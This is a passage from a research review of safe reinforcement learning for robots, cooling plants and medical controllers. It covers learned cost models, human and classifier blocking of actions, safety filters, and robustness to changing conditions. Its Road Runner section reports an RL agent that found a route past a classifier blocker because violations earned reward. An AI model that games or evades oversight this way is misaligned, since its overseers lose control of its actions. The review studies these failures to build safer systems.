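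Almost all of these results concern the final policy. The exception is a test of another part of PbCRL, a training term that rewards the cost model for giving different episodes clearly different costs. Halfway through training in the goal task, the policy's cost was 18.4 with this term and 24.8 without it, though both policies ended at about 18.5. The term therefore seems to bring the policy within its budget of 20 sooner, but this single measurement doesn't show how many violations occurred during training.

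### Learning from recordings alone

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) presents PreSa, a method that learns from a fixed set of recorded clips, with no trial and error after the data has been collected. People or a program compare pairs of clips by how well the task went, and separately label each clip safe or unsafe. PreSa trains the policy directly on these comparisons and labels, without a reward model or a cost model, because Gong and colleagues expect errors in such models to build up over a long task.

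PreSa starts from a policy that imitates all the recordings, good and bad. It scores each clip by how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to take the actions in it. For example, if the new policy is 1.1 times as likely to take each of 20 actions, the score is 20 × ln 1.1, or about 1.9. PreSa converts the difference between this score and the average for all clips into a probability that the clip is safe. If the average is 0.5, the difference is 1.4 and the probability is about 80%. Training uses a Lagrangian penalty to keep the average probability of the correct label above a set level, such as 95%. This makes the policy more likely to repeat safe behaviour and less likely to repeat unsafe behaviour.

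PreSa uses the average clip as its reference point, and it rarely worked as well at finding safe policies when Gong and colleagues removed that reference. The average clip is a weaker reference than a clip at the safety limit, because it separates safe from unsafe recordings without showing how much cost the policy will incur. Gong and colleagues also prove that a policy that separates the labelled clips well will probably also separate new clips well, and they present this as assurance that the policy will be safe in use. The proof assumes that the new clips come from the same source as the labelled ones. A new policy's actions lead to different situations, so the proof doesn't cover its behaviour once it is driving.

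The main experiments used 38 simulated tasks and 10,000 pairs of clips. A program with access to the true rewards and costs labelled the pairs. Gong and colleagues report that PreSa's average cost was 0.78 times the limit on ten representative Safety Gym tasks, but the average over all 21 Safety Gym tasks in their full results is 1.23 times the limit. The table uses the full results and counts the tasks on which each method's average cost was within the limit. A reward of 1 corresponds to the best recorded behaviour.

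| Method | Learns from | Tasks within the limit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | Comparisons and safety labels | 31 of 38 | 0.30 |
| Safe RLHF, adapted to control | Comparisons and safety labels | 11 of 38 (one more is level with it) | 0.39 |
| Imitation of clips labelled safe | Safety labels | 21 of 38 | 0.35 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) | True reward and cost | 21 of 38 | 0.54 |
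| Imitation of safe episodes | True cost | 31 of 38 | 0.34 |

PreSa was the safest method that learned from feedback, but it earned the least reward. The adapted Safe RLHF first learns reward and cost models and then runs CDT on them. Running CDT on the true rewards and costs instead nearly doubled the number of tasks within the limit, which supports the concern about errors in learned models. But imitating whole episodes known to be safe did as well as PreSa. An operator who can sort complete recordings by their true cost may not need PreSa, which is more complicated.

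Each task's cost is an average over three limits, which can hide failures at the strictest one. In a task where a drone flies in a circle, PreSa's average cost was 0.72 times the limit, but 1.34 times at the strictest limit. Flipping 20% of the safety labels in the same task raised the average cost to 1.2 times the limit.

PreSa needed fewer labels than the main experiments used. On eight of the tasks, the average cost was 0.81 with 10,000 pairs, 0.84 with 2,000 and 1.09 with 500. Comparisons between unsafe clips were also useful. When Gong and colleagues removed every pair in which both clips, or only the preferred one, were unsafe, the average cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77.

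In a second set of experiments, people compared and labelled clips of a simulated car crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. Gong and colleagues describe how they collected this feedback but don't say how many labels they used. People also judged drives by the finished policies, without knowing which method had produced each one. The percentages are the shares of these drives that they considered safe.

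| Method | Intersection | U-turn |
|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 87% | 83% |
| One overall preference for each pair | 80% | 73% |
| Safe RLHF, adapted to control | 70% | 55% |

The second row shows a method trained on a single judgement that mixed safety and task performance. Asking about the two separately led to safer driving, but each method was tested on only about 30 drives per task, so the gap at the intersection is about two drives. PreSa's cars still drove unsafely more than one time in eight.

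### Feedback that mixes safety with other wishes

Separate safety labels are not always available. For example, a company may have thousands of comparisons from customers who were never asked about safety. Lin and Brown try to recover the safety preferences reflected in such comparisons without estimating how much each preference influenced them. They first group the comparisons by what people seem to want, such as driving to a particular place, and learn a policy for each group. For a new task, another policy chooses which of these policies to use at each step and is rewarded only for the task.

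If everybody's preferred behaviour is safe, a combination of those behaviours should be safe too. Nobody has to find the safety limit, because the second policy is trained without a cost signal. But an operator then has no cost budget to tighten if the results are too dangerous. The supporting theorem assumes unlimited data and skills that are optimal for their groups, and Lin and Brown show that the bound on violations grows as the skills get worse.

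The experiments used six simulated tasks. A program generated the preferences from the true rewards and gave every simulated person the same safety rule. The table shows average results for the finished policies. Reward is relative to a method that knows the true safety rule, and violations are relative to a method that ignores safety.

| Method | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
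| Combined reward with equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Learned skills (two versions) | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Preferences about safety only | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| True safety rule | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The skills worked better than the combined reward, especially when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others and the combined reward mostly reflected that group's goals. Preferences about safety alone gave the best result of any learned method. This result and the driving results from Gong and colleagues suggest that it is worth asking people about safety separately where possible.

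When Lin and Brown flipped some of the preferences at random, violations rose but task reward hardly changed. A delivery company would find this failure hard to notice, since its cars would still arrive on time.

The reasons people give for their choices can also be used to separate safety from other preferences. DROPJ uses these reasons to strengthen preferences about safety. Nayak and colleagues instead train the reward model to predict both the choice and the reason. People annotated 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot, marking reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The researchers then added the learned reward to a hand-written one that already penalised collisions.

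The table shows how often the trained policy reached its goal without a collision, for two weights on the learned reward. *Smoothing* is a training penalty on rewards that are large or change quickly between steps.

| Reward model trained on | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% |
| Preferences with smoothing | 75.0% | 81.7% |
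| Preferences and reasons, with smoothing | 78.3% | 73.3% |

The hand-written reward alone succeeded 67.5% of the time, so plain preferences did not help. Reasons helped a little, but smoothing helped more and needed no extra human effort. At the higher weight, adding reasons to smoothing lowered the success rate, although the robot kept slightly further from obstacles. A robot that gets stuck also counts as a failure here, so the success rates don't show how many collisions the reasons prevented.

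A reason such as "safe clearance" explains only why one path was preferred to another. The preferred path may be farther from obstacles and still be too close to them. Nayak and colleagues' reward model therefore lacks a safety limit, as does one trained on preferences alone.

### Breaking the limit in order to learn it

A cost model needs examples from both sides of a safety limit to learn where it is. If every recording shows a car passing cyclists at 1.5 metres or more, and people label them all safe, the labels don't show whether 1 metre is safe. A policy may then pass at 1 metre to save time, and the cost model learns that this was wrong only after someone labels the clip.

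The studies had plenty of unsafe examples because they were run in simulation. In two of the tasks that Gong and colleagues examined, about three quarters of the clips were unsafe at the middle of the three limits. Lin and Brown deliberately trained agents that ignored safety and used the agents' experience as data. Li and colleagues took the first 18,000 of PbCRL's 20,000 questions from the experience of an agent trained with the true cost. Such an agent would not exist if the cost had to be learned. The violation figures for the finished policies exclude the violations in this data.

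The recordings were also not enough for PbCRL. When its cost model was trained only on the first 18,000 questions, the final policy had a cost of 22.7 in the goal task, over the budget of 20. The full method used the other 2,000 questions to judge the new policy's behaviour, which brought the cost down to 18.5. A real machine would have to carry out that behaviour before anyone could judge it.

The number of violations before a correction depends on how often people label episodes. If 10% of a new policy's episodes are unsafe and people label one episode in a hundred at random, the cost model would receive its first "unsafe" label after about 1,000 episodes on average, about 100 of them unsafe.

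## What is gained when a person or a program can block actions?

Blocking can prevent violations, whereas a cost model learned from labelled episodes corrects a policy only after they have happened. A person or a program checks each proposed action before it reaches the machine and replaces it if it looks dangerous. A person can recognise danger on sight, and a classifier can learn to imitate that person. A safety filter instead calculates the danger from a model of the machine. If the blocker catches every dangerous action, even an untrained policy causes no violations.

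### Four hours of supervised Pong

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person oversee a learning agent in three Atari games. They defined a catastrophe as an action that the overseer would find unacceptable even at the start of training. When the agent proposed one, the person replaced it with a safe action, and the agent received a penalty. After about four hours, a classifier trained on the person's recorded decisions took over for the rest of the training. The researchers set it to block doubtful actions too, because a missed catastrophe is worse than a needless block.

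Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so the researchers picked an outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders shooting one's own barriers, and in Road Runner losing a life on the first level. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

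An earlier version of the Road Runner classifier did much worse. An agent can score more in this game by dying at the right moment, because it then gets to repeat the first level. The classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the coyote. The classifier's training data probably contained nothing similar, and the death rate rose almost as high as it was without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

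When violations earn reward, training pushes the agent to find the ones the blocker misses. A cooling plant would have the same problem because letting the water get warmer saves electricity.

### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a classifier as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs as examples, and ρ (rho) is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 16,000 seconds, or four and a half hours.

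The ratio ρ was low because an untrained agent constantly attempts catastrophic actions. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. Starting with an agent that already avoided catastrophes in a similar game would have increased the labelling time to 110 days. Pretraining therefore makes the agent's first actions safer but greatly increases the labelling time needed to train this kind of blocker.

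People must also watch for longer when dangers are hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the places where it can fall. Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching that many frames would take at least a year. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, also call the human labour needed for complex real-world tasks prohibitive. They hope to reduce it by having the robot ask for help and explain its behaviour.

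Saunders and colleagues suggest looking for catastrophes on purpose, perhaps with an agent trained in simulation to find them. This would lower ρ, but on a real machine it would make safety depend entirely on the overseer's attention.

### Corrections on real robot arms

Recent work on robot arms uses human intervention mainly to speed up learning. In HIL-SERL, a widely used system, an operator takes over the arm with a 3D mouse when it goes wrong, and the corrections join the training data. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead treats each takeover as a preference for the operator's action over the one the policy proposed at that moment. Training moves the policy towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one.

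The strength of this push depends on whether the operator's action still looks better than the policy's own. Its target value is

β = 1 / (1 + exp(Q_policy − Q_human))

where each Q is the estimated future reward of an action. If the operator's action has a value of 0.9 and the policy's has 0.3, β is about 0.65. Once the policy's own action also reaches 0.9, β falls to 0.5. In states where nobody intervened, training pushes β towards zero.

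Mo and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with a real Franka arm. The table shows success rates after training, when the policies ran without human help. SILRI is an earlier method that trains the policy partly to imitate the operator's corrections.

| Task | HIL-SERL | SILRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell from above | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 16% | 66% | 68% |

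The operator intervened less often as training went on. Mo and colleagues plot the intervention rates but give no totals, and they did not count collisions or excessive force. A falling intervention rate suggests safer behaviour, but the rate also depends on what the operator will tolerate.

Their sandbag experiment bears on blocking because it compares only protecting the robot with also showing it what to do. The operator normally moved the arm to a useful position near the desired path. When the operator only moved it away from danger, the robot learned less: OHP-RL's success rate dropped from 68% to 52%, and SILRI's from 66% to 30%.

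*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) hands most of the operator's work to a program. At intervals, the program lets the policy act, steers the arm back towards a demonstrated path, or runs a structured plan for the task based on the positions of the objects. On five tasks with a real UR7e arm, a person controlled 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL. The average success rate was 90%, compared with 84% for HIL-SERL.

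The arm still needed help on 56% of the steps, nearly all of it from the program, which relied on a lot of prior knowledge. Without the structured plan or human help, the policy never succeeded on either of the two tasks Lin and colleagues used for this test. The 0.77% counts only the time a person spent in control. People still took over in emergencies, mostly early in training, so someone presumably had to watch throughout. Lin and colleagues did not report violations either.

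### A car approaching a wall

Safety filters replace the person's judgement with a calculation. Many use a *control barrier function*, written h, which is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use the standard rule

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α (alpha) is a positive number that someone has to choose. The rule lets the system approach its limit, but more and more slowly.

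For a car driving towards a wall, h can be the distance to the wall in metres. A car moving at speed v gets v metres closer each second, so the rule becomes v ≤ αh. If α is 0.5 per second, the car may drive at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away and up to 2 metres per second at 4 metres, and its speed must be zero at the wall.

If the policy proposes 3 metres per second at a distance of 4 metres, the filter lowers the speed to 2 metres per second, the smallest change that satisfies the rule. A tenth of a second later, the car is 3.8 metres away and its limit is 1.9 metres per second. The filter would not change a proposal to move at 1 metre per second or to reverse.

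The guarantee depends on how often the filter acts. If it acted every three seconds, a car allowed to drive at 2 metres per second when it is 4 metres from the wall could travel 6 metres before the filter acted again, so it would hit the wall. Yang and colleagues prove that the rule carries over from continuous time to discrete time steps, with an error that shrinks as the steps get shorter. They consider steps of 0.01 seconds or less to be typical for simulators.

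The example also assumes that the car can change speed instantly. At 100 metres, the rule allows 50 metres per second, but a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 156 metres to stop from that speed. A valid barrier function has to account for the car's limited braking, so that a car that starts in a safe state can always remain in one.

*Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, in a simulated air hockey task, a learner whose safety layer had a badly defined limit did about as poorly on safety as one with no safety layer.

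### A safety layer that slows learning

That safety layer, ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold), reshapes the whole set of available actions so that any action the policy chooses is safe, provided the model of the robot is accurate. Near a limit, it reduces movement towards the limit but not movement along it. For example, a car close to a wall could still drive parallel to it at full speed.

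*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) demonstrates ATACOM, a safety layer, on a real robot that plays air hockey. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a talk on the method, reports that the policy succeeded 86% of the time in simulation, 12% when it first moved to the real robot, and 71% after more training there. A safety layer can therefore let a pretrained policy recover much of the performance it loses in the move from simulation to a real robot.

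However, ATACOM slows learning, especially at the start. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to ATACOM also reducing movement away from a limit. If a car half a metre from the wall tries to reverse at 2 metres per second, ATACOM slows it down, although reversing is the safe action. The policy then tends to get stuck near the limit.

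Magliano and colleagues' version first calculates which limits an action would bring the robot closer to, and ignores the rest. They compared it with the earlier version on simulated air hockey and drone tasks, with 15 runs each. The new version learned faster in every task and generally performed better at the end. They show this only as learning curves, without giving a number for the improvement.

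Violations were close to zero with both versions, and the new one usually had the same number or fewer. But in the first part of training, when unsafe exploration is the greatest concern, its freer movement could lead to more violations. Magliano and colleagues add that faster movement may cause small violations because their model leaves out the motors' torque and the low-level controller.

### What each blocker must know

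A filter can protect the machine as soon as training starts, but only if engineers can write down the limit and predict how actions affect it. The talk on ATACOM lists both requirements as limitations. Engineers have to set the limits in advance, verify them for each task, and fully know the system's dynamics.

In the cooling plant, the limit is easy to write, since h can be 27 °C minus the server room temperature. The filter also needs a prediction of how much the room will warm over the next five minutes at each chilled-water temperature, or it may allow water that is too warm.

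Human intervention is attractive for dangers that are hard to define, such as passing a cyclist too closely, because a human overseer does not need equations to block an unsafe action. But the overseer must recognise the danger, know a safe alternative and act in time. A classifier that replaces the overseer also needs many examples of attempted violations.

An extension called D-ATACOM learns the limit from data instead, which brings back the problem of having to break a limit to learn it. D-ATACOM normally begins with a period of unconstrained movement. In a simulated air hockey task, Magliano and colleagues removed this period, fixed the safety margin and had the software learn the limit directly. Violations fell and learning sped up. The researchers attribute the safety gain mostly to the shorter unconstrained period.

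### Does the training or the blocker prevent violations?

If a pretrained policy trains with a filter and nothing breaks, we can't tell from the record alone whether the policy was safe or the filter caught its mistakes. Yang and colleagues partly separated these explanations by training a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, with or without a filter, and with or without a penalty for proposing actions that the filter would change. The table shows how often the finished policies succeeded in 1,000 random test layouts.

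| Added during training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained only with the filter did very well while the filter was in place. Once the filter was removed, it did worse than a policy that had never had any protection, probably because the filter had kept it from experiencing the results of the bad actions it proposed. Most of the safety of the policies that worked without a filter came from the penalty. When the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's movement, combining the filter and the penalty had a clearer advantage over the penalty alone (91.7% against 87.6%).

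Yang and colleagues report that both versions with a filter avoided violations while learning. The filter therefore kept training safe, but the safety of the finished policy came mostly from the penalty.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a related problem. If the policy proposes a speed of 3 metres per second and the filter lowers it to 2, training must record the outcome as the result of driving at 2. Otherwise, the policy learns that driving at 3 is harmless.

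An agent trained with a penalty still needs the blocker while learning continues. Saunders and colleagues found that their Pong agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 80 episodes even after it had mastered the game. The rate fell to about one in 330 when they stopped the learning, and to zero when they also removed the randomness from the agent's choices. Removing only the randomness did not help. They attribute the attempts to forgetting, because an agent that avoids a danger gets no more reminders of it and later updates can erase what it learned.

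Isolating the effect of pretraining would take four groups of learners on the same task, one for each combination of with or without pretraining and with or without a blocker. If the two groups with a blocker had equally few violations during learning, pretraining would not have improved safety while the blocker was running. The tests in which SOOPER's switch made a standard learner safe cover only the groups with pretraining.

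On a real machine, the group with neither protection would be too dangerous to run. Researchers could instead keep the blocker on for every group and count attempted violations, as Saunders and colleagues did. Attempts are an imperfect substitute, because a learner that crashed would end up in different situations and learn different things than one that was blocked.

### How fast a person can react

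Saunders and colleagues' overseer needed 0.8 seconds per observation, and they estimated that a human needs at least 0.1 seconds. They slowed the games down to give the overseer enough time, but a robot's fall can't be slowed down in the same way.

The robot arm in the UniIntervene++ experiments took about ten steps a second, or roughly eight in the 0.8 seconds an overseer needs to judge an action. An operator can cope with that if the arm moves slowly and its mistakes develop gradually. Yang and colleagues' humanoid robot makes 50 decisions a second, so it makes 40 before an overseer has judged the first, and five even if the overseer reacts in the human minimum of 0.1 seconds. Fast control in a power grid is similar, since alternating current at 50 hertz completes 40 cycles in 0.8 seconds. Such systems have to block individual actions automatically, although a person could still veto slower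 decisions, such as a battery's schedule for the next hour.

If a cooling plant makes a decision every five minutes, a person has plenty of time to judge each one. At 0.8 seconds each, judging all 288 decisions in a day would take less than four minutes. But the person also needs warning of danger. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment, which would exclude a sudden chiller shutdown.

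Slow systems also make it hard to replace the overseer with a classifier. At Pong's ratio of 166 observations per catastrophe, collecting 120 examples from the cooling plant would take 69 days. At the ratio for an agent that already avoids catastrophes, it would take 114 years. For a well-pretrained controller on a slow plant, keeping a person in the loop or writing a filter is more practical than waiting for enough near misses to train a classifier.

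## Do learned controllers stay safe when conditions change?

A controller can cool a building for a year without overheating the server room and then fail in its second summer. A safety filter may fail with it if the filter's predictions rest on how the plant behaved when it was new. Three kinds of change matter here:

- **The physical system.** A chiller wears out, a robot picks up a heavier load, or the weather is hotter than it ever was in training.
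- **The sensors.** A thermometer drifts, a reading arrives late, or a camera fails.
- **The situations that the reward model must judge.** The controller reaches states unlike any that people have compared or labelled.

The safety limit can also change, for instance when new servers tolerate less heat than the old ones. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most methods fix their constraints at design time, and that a shift in conditions can invalidate what a controller has learned about which actions are safe.

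### Training on many simulated variants

Domain randomisation is the usual way to prepare a policy for changes in the physical system, or for the move from a simulator to a real machine. Engineers list the properties they are unsure about, such as the chiller's capacity and how fast the basement warms, and choose a range for each, perhaps 70% to 110% of the rated capacity for the chiller. The simulator draws new values from these ranges for every training episode, so the policy has to find actions that work across them. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez list domain randomisation as one of the main routes to robustness, alongside training against an opponent that alters the simulator to lower the policy's reward.

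Training prepares the policy only for variation the designers thought of. A capacity range of 70% to 110% leaves out a chiller at half capacity, and no capacity range includes a chiller that shuts itself down when its pressure gets too high.

Even within the ranges of conditions used in training, the policy gets little practice with extreme combinations. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) varied the gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction of simulated robots. If the simulator draws the five values independently, all of them land in the top fifth of their ranges about once in 3,000 episodes. Training lasted two million steps, or 2,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, so such a combination would occur less than once on average.

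Kwon and colleagues trained with values between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested with more obstacles and with values of 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5. They gave six existing safe-learning methods the true values of all five properties. Two kept violations low but earned little reward, and the other four varied widely. A policy that has never driven on a very slippery floor may drive poorly there, even when it is given the floor's exact slipperiness.

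Their own method has to infer the conditions. It starts with a dynamics model pretrained on a million recorded steps, which represents a robot's movement as a mixture of basic patterns. On an unfamiliar robot, it finds the mixture that best fits the latest steps. A shield then predicts where each possible action would lead, and allows an action only if

predicted distance to danger − 2Γ > 0

where Γ (gamma) is the size of the model's recent prediction errors. (The formula also contains a factor for how sharply the distance can change, taken here as 1.) If 98% of recent predictions were within 5 cm, the robot must expect to stay more than 10 cm from an obstacle. If the floor gets slippery and the errors grow to 20 cm, the required distance grows to 40 cm. The margin widens only after predictions have started to fail, so a sudden change can still cause a collision.

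The shield, combined with a training penalty for risky actions, gave the best balance of reward and violations in the altered simulators. Kwon and colleagues report this in plots of three training runs per method, and they warn that the shield may fail under extreme conditions that its pretraining data covered poorly.

### One patient in training, nine in the test

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) say in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that research on domain randomisation has mostly measured reward and left safety largely unexplored. They measured safety directly in a simulator of diabetes treatment. A glucose sensor and an insulin pump form a cyber-physical system whose physical part, the patient's body, differs from one person to the next.

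For each age group and type of diabetes, researchers trained a policy on one simulated patient and then used it to treat nine others. Seven of the eight learning methods kept glucose in the healthy range 83% to 89% of the time for the training patients, but only 74% to 78% for the new ones. A drop of ten percentage points means about two and a half more hours a day outside the range. All seven methods met both training targets, more than 80% of the time in range and a clinical risk index below 5, on the training patients but missed both on the new ones. The eighth method performed poorly throughout, keeping glucose in range 37% of the time for the training patients and 39% for the others.

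This experiment trained on only one patient, about the narrowest training possible, so it shows how large the problem can get but not how much training on varied patients would reduce it.

Kwon, Lamp and Feng also added a shield that forecasts each patient's glucose and steers the policy away from doses likely to be unsafe. Depending on the learning method, the shield changed time in range by −0.2 to +8 points for type 1 diabetes, +2 to +14 for type 2 with a pump, and +1 to +12 for type 2 without a pump. In the last group, three methods gained time in range but had larger swings in glucose. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made treatment worse than no shield. It gave large insulin doses for high readings, which pushed glucose too low, and then recommended food, which pushed it up again.

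The clinical limit is 70 mg/dL, but the forecasting shield adds a safety margin by discouraging any dose that it predicts will take glucose below 80. If the forecast is too high by at most 10 mg/dL with 95% probability, a dose that passes the check keeps glucose at or above 70 with at least 95% probability. This holds only if the forecast is that accurate for the new patient, and an unannounced meal can make it less accurate. The shield also stops using its forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors there made it intervene too often, so the margin gives no protection in that range.

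### Noise, disturbances and changed parts

In *Fuz-RL*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested controllers that balanced a pole on a cart or flew a small drone in simulation. They tested the same controllers after adding random noise to the sensor readings, disturbing the controllers' actions, or changing physical properties such as the pole's length and the drone's mass.

Wan and colleagues' method, Fuz-RL, can be added to existing safe-learning algorithms. During training, it considers altered copies of each state at ten levels of severity and gives extra weight to those that lower the expected reward or raise the expected cost. Wan and colleagues argue that faults can do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. A thermometer that reads one degree low and a weak chiller might each be harmless alone, but a plant with both could overheat.

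The table shows the share of constraint violations, averaged over four tasks, for three algorithms with and without Fuz-RL. CUP and CPPO are other methods for learning under a safety constraint.

| Algorithm | Sensor noise | Disturbed actions | Changed physical properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34% → 27% | 45% → 37% | 34% → 24% |
| CUP | 17% → 15% | 36% → 28% | 19% → 16% |
| CPPO | 44% → 29% | 43% → 37% | 38% → 30% |

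Fuz-RL lowered all of these averages, although violations rose slightly in two of the individual tests. Even with Fuz-RL, most of the average violation rates are above 25%, which would be unacceptable for a real drone. The choice of algorithm mattered at least as much as adding Fuz-RL. CUP without Fuz-RL violated its limits less often than PPO-Lagrangian with it under all three kinds of change, although it also earned less reward. The averages combine mild and severe disturbances and are reported without undisturbed runs for comparison, so they don't show how many of the violations the changes caused.

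Robustness can also drop abruptly as noise increases. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes a learner with a recovery policy that steps in to prevent falls. The researchers retrained it on a simulated two-legged runner with random noise added to every action. The average number of falls was 164 without noise and 182 at a noise level of 0.05, a difference well within the variation between runs. It rose to 388 at 0.10 and 1,659 at 0.20, where the noise was about as strong as the recovery policy's actions. These figures come from training with noise, so they provide little evidence about how a finished policy would handle noise it had not encountered before.

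Training against deliberate disturbances can keep a controller safe when test conditions resemble those in training. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports almost no safety violations for simulated robots trained against disturbances chosen to cause them.

### Small sensor errors can erase a safety margin

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of sensor errors in safe reinforcement learning. The researchers took simulated robots that almost never broke their limits and added small errors to the robots' observations, chosen to do as much harm as possible. The robots had to stay between two boundaries and under a speed limit in the running tasks, and inside a safe zone in the circling tasks.

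The table gives the average violation cost per episode. The third and fourth columns give this cost under the most harmful of three kinds of error, before and after the safer of two versions of robust training. The last column shows how much that training reduced the reward when there were no errors.

| Task | No errors | Harmful errors | Harmful errors, robust training | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
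| Car, running | 0.2 | 184 | 0.0 | 10% |
| Drone, running | 0.0 | 79 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1.3 | 121 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Car, circling | 1.3 | 89 | 2.2 | 39% |
| Drone, circling | 4.6 | 29 | 6.8 | 49% |
| Four-legged robot, circling | 4.5 | 81 | 5.7 | 34% |

Training with random sensor noise was a poor substitute, leaving costs between 28 and 184 under the same tests. Real faults are rarely chosen to do harm, so a drifting sensor should usually cause fewer violations than the third column suggests, but the column does show that the policies had little safety margin.

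Liu and colleagues explain that when taking more risk earns more reward, the best permitted policy takes all the risk its safety constraint allows. A cooling plant that saves electricity by holding the server room at 26.9 °C, just under a limit of 27 °C, will exceed that limit if its thermometer reads 0.2 °C too low.

An operator who watches only the reward may not notice that a controller has become less safe. In the car's running task, reward rose from 561 to 625 while the violation cost rose from almost zero to 184.

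*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) tests agents on sensors that fail outright. The agents use a world model to recognise surprising readings and choose which sensors to rely on. In a driving simulator, up to five sensors could fail without the agent being told which, but at least one always kept working. The tests therefore don't cover a failure of every sensor at once, which could happen to thermometers that share a power supply. A slow drift might also never look surprising to the agent.

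### Right answers for the wrong reason

A reward model can fail even when the machine and its sensors work properly. Suppose people compare recordings of the cooling plant and always prefer those with a cool server room. On hot afternoons, the room is warm and the chiller runs at high power. The reward model could learn to penalize either warm rooms or high chiller power, because both rules would match most of people's choices. A controller trained on the second rule would switch the chiller off.

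Researchers call this *causal confusion*, relying on something that merely accompanies what people care about. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in simulated robot arms, using 52,326 comparisons generated from the true reward. They checked each reward model on new comparisons, trained a policy on it, and trained another policy on the true reward.

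| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the policy learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Almost all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance left to go was nearly always positive, and smaller was better. The reward model therefore learned to score smaller values higher, when it should have given the highest score to zero. The distance is zero at the mouth and negative behind the head, so the model scored positions behind the head higher than the mouth itself.

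The new comparisons did not expose this error because they came from the same kind of recordings as the old ones. Training a policy then produced behaviour that the recordings did not cover, and the reward model was wrong about that behaviour. In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one, so better optimisation would not have helped. Tien and colleagues found that a reward model with higher accuracy on held-out comparisons sometimes led to a worse policy.

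In the same study, irrelevant measurements also made the reaching task harder. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the size of the action, but the model also received the arm's joint angles and speeds. The more of these it received, the worse the policy became.

In a newer study, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), people explain their choices. The paper gives the example of a robot that should pick up large boxes. If the large box is red and the small one blue in every comparison, the reward model can predict every choice from colour alone. It may then choose a small red box over a large blue one.

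ReCouPLe uses a language model to turn the reason for a preference, such as "it picks up the large box", into a direction in the space where the reward model represents clips. It splits each clip's representation into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it. For example, if the representation is (3, 4) and the reason points along the first axis, the parts are (3, 0) and (0, 4). Training makes the reward model use the first part to explain the preference and discourages it from using the second. When the colours in simulated robot tasks were swapped, ReCouPLe's reward accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of methods without this split. On new tasks, its policies performed up to twice as well as theirs.

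Policies that imitate people can learn to rely on irrelevant cues on real robots. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book was lying on top. In the demonstrations, each movement appeared more often with a particular background colour, so a policy could learn to choose the movement by colour. A method that finds the demonstrations responsible for failures and rebalances the data reached 84% success.

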